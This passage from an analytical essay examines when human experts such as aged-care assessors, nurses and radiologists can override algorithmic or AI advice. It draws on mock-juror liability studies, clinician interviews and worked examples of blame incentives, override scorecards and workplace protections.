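Both options are fairer than relying on the older person to object. Someone with dementia or a disease that progresses quickly may not manage to submit a written request within 28 days, and the assessor already knows the case.

An override would be faster than a referral to the department and would create less work. If assessors disagreed strongly with only 2 per cent of 200,000 results a year and referred each one, there would be 4,000 referrals. In the first five months of Support at Home, the department finalised 181 reviews, or about 36 a month, and at that pace 4,000 would take more than nine years. The department has since worked faster and could hire more reviewers. But if it limits referrals to "exceptional circumstances", most assessors who disagree will be no better off. Assessments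 were already slow before the new programme began. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for one in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days.

The arguments for referral are consistency and cost. If assessors raised those 4,000 people by one level each, the extra cost would be between A$21 million and A$80 million a year. That is small beside an aged care budget of A$44 billion, although it would grow as each year's cases were added to those of earlier years. If assessors raised the level in 20 per cent of assessments, the cost would be ten times as high, and some of the old regional differences would probably return. The Ombudsman's proposed test is based on the older person's interests, so assessors would have far more reason to raise a level than to lower one.

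The government could limit that risk without making everyone wait. A higher level chosen by an assessor could take effect at once, and the department could review a sample of these changes, especially from organisations that made unusually many. Three months at one level too high would cost about A$1,300 to A$5,000. But the department would sometimes have to take help away from someone who had begun to rely on it.

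Referral makes more sense for priority than for funding. An assessor can judge how much help a woman needs by talking to her, but her place in the queue also depends on the needs of people the assessor hasn't met. If the number of packages is fixed, moving her up makes somebody else wait longer. A central team could compare urgent cases, but it would have to answer within days. For the mother with the neurological disease, an answer after several months would have been little better than the wait her family complained about.

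## What objecting costs the expert

A right to object achieves little if using it is worse for staff than keeping quiet. If Australia does let its assessors override the algorithm, some will probably still accept results they think are wrong, because an assessor who raises someone's funding has to write down a reason and may have to defend it to an auditor months later, whereas accepting the algorithm's result requires no explanation.

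### Four outcomes and the blame for each

An expert can follow the advice or reject it, and the advice can turn out right or wrong.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | Nothing goes wrong, and nobody asks about her decision. | The patient suffers harm. People may ask why she didn't notice, but she can say that she followed the system. |
| She rejects it | The patient suffers harm, and the record shows that the system had the right answer. | She prevents the harm, but often nobody can tell that it would have happened. |

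Let *B*f be the blame for following wrong advice, *B*r the blame for rejecting right advice, and *p* the chance that the advice is wrong. Following the advice then costs her *pB*f on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − *p*)*B*r. If she cared only about blame, she would reject the advice when:

*p* > *B*r / (*B*r + *B*f)

The adjudicator's rule from earlier applies here, with blame to the expert in place of harm to the patient. If rejecting right advice brings her three times as much blame as following wrong advice, she has to be 75 per cent sure the advice is wrong before she rejects it. She would then carry out advice that she thought had a 70 per cent chance of being wrong, even if both mistakes were equally bad for the patient.

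An expert who only objects should attract less blame, because an adjudicator makes the decision. But if she was wrong, her colleagues can still blame her for the delay.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject advice

Few negligence cases involving medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers estimate how much blame doctors would face by asking members of the public to judge invented cases. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each person read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. In all four versions, the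 doctor's choice harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that choice.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side. These were the average ratings, where a higher number means less blame:

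| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The later paper prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

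All four groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was non-standard, Americans in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who accepted it, and in the later samples the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent.

Blame can be roughly estimated by subtracting a rating from the maximum of 7. On the 2020 figures, a doctor who cared only about blame would need to be about 72 per cent sure that standard advice was wrong before rejecting it. On the 2023 American figures, the doctor would need to be 59 per cent sure. These percentages show only the direction and rough size of the pressure on the expert, because the ratings are not verdicts.

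Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the original pattern held, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71 among Americans. People may have become less impressed by AI in those three years. The researchers also worded the question a little differently, which could explain part of the change.

Both papers present their results as good news for medical AI, because negligence law seems unlikely to stop doctors from using it. But the same results give an expert who thinks the advice is wrong a reason to keep quiet. That reason is strongest when the system recommends what most doctors would do anyway. Adam Hart faced this situation, since the alert and the hospital's protocol both called for fluids.

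The experiments leave out the likelihood of harm, which Tobia and colleagues point out also affects the risk of liability. A doctor who is very confident that the advice would injure her patient may be safer rejecting it, because a patient who comes to no harm has no claim.

### Radiologists who disagree with the software

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a similar experiment with more than 1,300 people, led by the university's Michael Bernstein. Participants read about radiologists who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Depending on the version, the radiologist had no AI, an AI that also missed the problem, or an AI that found it.

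For the brain bleed, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had no AI, 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the difference came from the AI's answer.

Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, telling participants what share of the AI's negative results were wrong cut support for the patient from half to a third. Bernstein says people have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict AI once they know it makes errors. But this drop in support was for a radiologist who agreed with the AI, so it doesn't measure how much the information helps one who objected.

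The two lines of research conflict on how rejecting correct advice affects judgments of the doctor. In the radiology case, it made participants much more likely to find against the doctor. In the cancer case, rejecting correct advice made little difference when that advice was non-standard. The most likely explanation is that the cancer doctor who rejected the unusual dose could defend the choice as standard care, whereas no accepted practice excuses a radiologist for missing a visible bleed. If so, an expert takes a smaller risk when she can point to a guideline that supports her objection.

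The studies also differ on whether agreeing with the system protects a doctor. Tobia and colleagues found the highest ratings for accepting standard advice, but they had no version without AI, so they could not tell whether the AI's support had helped. In the radiology study, agreement with the AI lowered support for the patient by only about six percentage points compared with having no AI, while disagreement raised it by almost 20. These figures suggest that a doctor who follows the system mainly avoids the penalty for disagreeing with it.

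Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested a possible remedy. In it, 282 mock jurors read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had again detected. Nearly 75 per cent decided that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when he read it both before and after the AI's result.

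The jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist who had formed his own view. This supports having experts commit to an opinion first, and it eases the earlier worry that a recorded plan would count against them. However, he had also read the scan twice instead of once, so the jurors may have rewarded the extra care. More than half of them still found against him. Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, that a second reading takes more time.

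None of these experiments used live witnesses or had jurors deliberate together. All were about doctors, so a nurse who refuses a treatment ordered by someone senior to her may get a different reaction.

### What clinicians expect to happen

Clinicians can worry about being blamed without knowing the jury research. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, described the incentive to Penn State Health News: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He thinks patients suffer when radiologists go along with the software to protect themselves, because this leads to unnecessary scans and tests.

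*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes mock consultations that 21 diabetes and obstetrics clinicians held with actors for the Shared CAIRE project in England. The clinicians thought they were using a working AI tool, but the researchers had written its output in advance, and some of its advice contradicted clinical guidance. Several clinicians who disagreed with the tool began to doubt themselves, and one said it had made her "second guess myself quite a lot". Another felt under pressure to start a patient on insulin but would have been more comfortable continuing with changes to diet and exercise.

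All 21 expected to be liable if a patient came to harm. Lawton and colleagues agree with them about the current law, and add that rejecting a recommendation gives a lawyer an obvious line of questioning in court. A member of the project's patient panel thought that clinicians would have little defence if the records contained both their information and the AI's decision.

The team uses the term "algorithmic deference" for following advice against one's own judgement, sometimes to protect oneself from liability. Unlike automation bias, it affects clinicians who have already decided that the advice is wrong, so changing the consequences they face might reduce it.

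Fear of liability can also make clinicians more careful. In one version of the experiment, the patient had already agreed to a treatment with the tool, and the clinician only had to sign it off. Every clinician given this choice asked to see the patient instead. The project's funder had an interest in the subject, because it was set up by an organisation that defends doctors against negligence claims, but this result doesn't fit the simple claim that liability makes doctors follow a tool's advice.

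Some other clinicians have similar worries. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Psychiatrists and other doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk when their assessment did not match the software's. Mastrianni and colleagues, who found that some emergency care providers thought recommendations could bias their decisions, call for clear policies on who is liable when staff use such tools.

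Experts with worries like these might disagree with the system less over time, but so would experts who had come to trust it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the software's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. They may have learned when the software was reliable, or found that disagreeing wasn't worth the trouble. To tell which, a hospital would have to check whether the kinds of rejections that radiologists stopped making had been right.

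### Pressure and discipline at work

Nurses usually face a more immediate threat from their employer than from a jury. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that a sepsis alert had flagged a cancer patient of Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who later questioned the hospital's BioButton. Beebe believed the alert was wrong. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she turned out to be mistaken. She took the blood sample that the protocol required, and the patient did not have sepsis.

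Nobody disciplined Beebe, because she complied. Staff who give in to a threat don't appear in disciplinary records, so those records are a poor measure of the pressure on staff. The same article cited a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 nurses, of whom 24 per cent said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against a patient's interests. Among those nurses, 17 per cent could override it, 31 per cent could not, and 34 per cent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on this subject and nurses chose whether to answer, so the percentages may not apply to nurses generally.

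The families' lawsuit alleges that managers at naviHealth, the company with the 1 per cent target, disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the software's predictions. The company says the software was only a guide.

Neither published account of Hart's case mentions any discipline after he refused to start the fluids.

### Time and override scorecards

Objecting also takes time, which an organisation can easily overlook because it receives no bill for it. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the expert objects 125 times and is right 30 times. If each objection takes six minutes to write and discuss, she spends 12.5 hours on them, or 25 minutes for every error she identifies. The hospital could find that time very well spent, but if she has to make it up after her shift, she will probably object only when she is nearly certain.

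Experts also spend time checking advice they doubt before they file a form. One of the Shared CAIRE clinicians said that in real life she would have gone back to the written guidelines after seeing a surprising recommendation. A hospital could count this checking as part of the job when it sets staffing levels or targets, so that the staff who check most carefully don't look like the slowest.

An individual override scorecard, which lists how often each person departed from the advice and how those cases turned out, can make matters worse. If it lists only objections, it shows 95 mistakes for the expert in the example and none for a colleague who never objects, even though that colleague let all 50 of the system's errors through. An expert can therefore keep a clean record by agreeing with everything.

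A fair scorecard would therefore also sample the advice each person accepted. It would have to allow for differences between patients, because a nurse on a dialysis ward has good reason to question a standard fluid protocol more often than nurses on other wards. Small numbers would still be a problem, as they are for loan officers. Someone who objects five times a year and is right 24 per cent of the time has about a one in four chance of getting none right in a given year.

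### Which protections would help

The simplest protection is a clause that forbids penalties for overriding the system, which both the Kansas hospital template and the proposed Right to Override Act include. But a manager can still punish the expert for the delay, or for refusing to follow instructions, without mentioning the algorithm. The clause also doesn't protect an expert whom a patient sues. A stronger clause would require an employer who penalizes an expert soon after an objection to prove that the objection was not the reason.

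Nurses' unions have started to win contract terms on AI. The California Nurses Association said its agreement with the University of California, ratified in November 2025, gave nurses a central role in choosing and designing new technology. The New York State Nurses Association said the contracts that ended a strike at large New York City hospitals in early 2026 included safeguards on AI. A say in choosing a system can prevent bad advice before any patient is at risk, but it doesn't protect a nurse who objects once the system is running. She may get more help from an older provision in most union contracts, which requires the employer to show just cause for discipline and has an outside arbitrator settle disputes.

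Another protection is to keep records of objections out of disciplinary proceedings. In American aviation, for example, pilots can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, and the aviation authority generally may not use those reports to penalise them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. But those reports arrive after the flight, when nobody needs to act on them at once, whereas a warning about a patient has to identify the patient and reach whoever is treating her.

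A hospital could deal with this by recording the clinical facts, such as "dialysis catheter noted", in the chart and the analysis of who had been right in a separate file. A 2005 US law keeps much of the safety analysis that hospitals send to specialist organisations out of lawsuits, and forbids retaliation against staff who report in good faith. It does not cover the patient's medical record, so a lawyer could still read what the nurse wrote there.

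Having to give reasons for an objection can also protect the expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a clinician may be liable for following wrong advice as well as for rejecting right advice. It cites an opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises clinicians to record their reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. A short note explaining what the system missed is probably a better defence than an unexplained click on "override", and even a good reason may be hard to reconstruct years later.

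Pooling objections across staff lets an organisation study them without exposing anyone. If 40 nurses make five objections each, the hospital has 200, enough to estimate the share that are right to within about six percentage points. Management is also less likely to dismiss an objection as one person's attitude if ten nurses have made it about the same protocol. But on a small ward everyone may know who objected, and pooling hides which nurses have unusually good judgement.

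Patient Safety Learning's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) summarises a white paper that argues for changing the law because clinicians may be exposed to liability when AI influences their decisions. Lawton and colleagues suggest that companies selling recommendation systems should compensate clinicians held liable for following them. This is fair to a doctor who reasonably trusted the software, but it could discourage objections. If wrongly following advice and wrongly rejecting it bring equal blame, an expert who wants to minimise blame needs to be more than 50 per cent sure the advice is wrong before rejecting it. Halving the blame for wrongly following it raises this threshold to 67 per cent. An indemnity should therefore also cover clinicians who reject advice in good faith and record why.

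### Whether free objections become careless

The obvious argument against this protection is that people take less care when their mistakes have no consequences for them. The table tests this argument on the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, with the same system and adjudicator. The changes in the experts' behaviour are invented.

| Experts' situation | Share of errors they object to | Share of correct answers they object to | Objections | Share that are right | Final error rate |
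|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 10% | 125 | 24% | 3.55% |
| Punished for wrong objections | 30% | 4% | 53 | 28% | 4.18% |
| No penalty and no feedback | 80% | 20% | 230 | 17% | 3.7% |
| No penalty, with feedback | 80% | 8% | 116 | 34% | 2.56% |

Punishing experts makes their objections more accurate but leads to worse decisions, because they stop reporting some of the errors they notice. Removing the penalty without giving feedback nearly doubles the adjudicator's work and, in this example, slightly raises the error rate. Doing so would lower the error rate if experts objected to fewer than about 18 per cent of correct answers.

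The last row assumes that experts learn from feedback, which is more likely for ward nurses than for loan officers. Experts should get feedback privately and soon, and it should cover the errors they let through as well as their mistaken objections. If it covers only mistaken objections, experts will feel mildly punished and object less.

The reviewer should judge an objection by what the expert could have known at the time. An employer can still reasonably discipline an expert who objects without looking at the patient, or who objects to everything to avoid work. The employer can prove either from the expert's behavior, without using the outcome of any single case.
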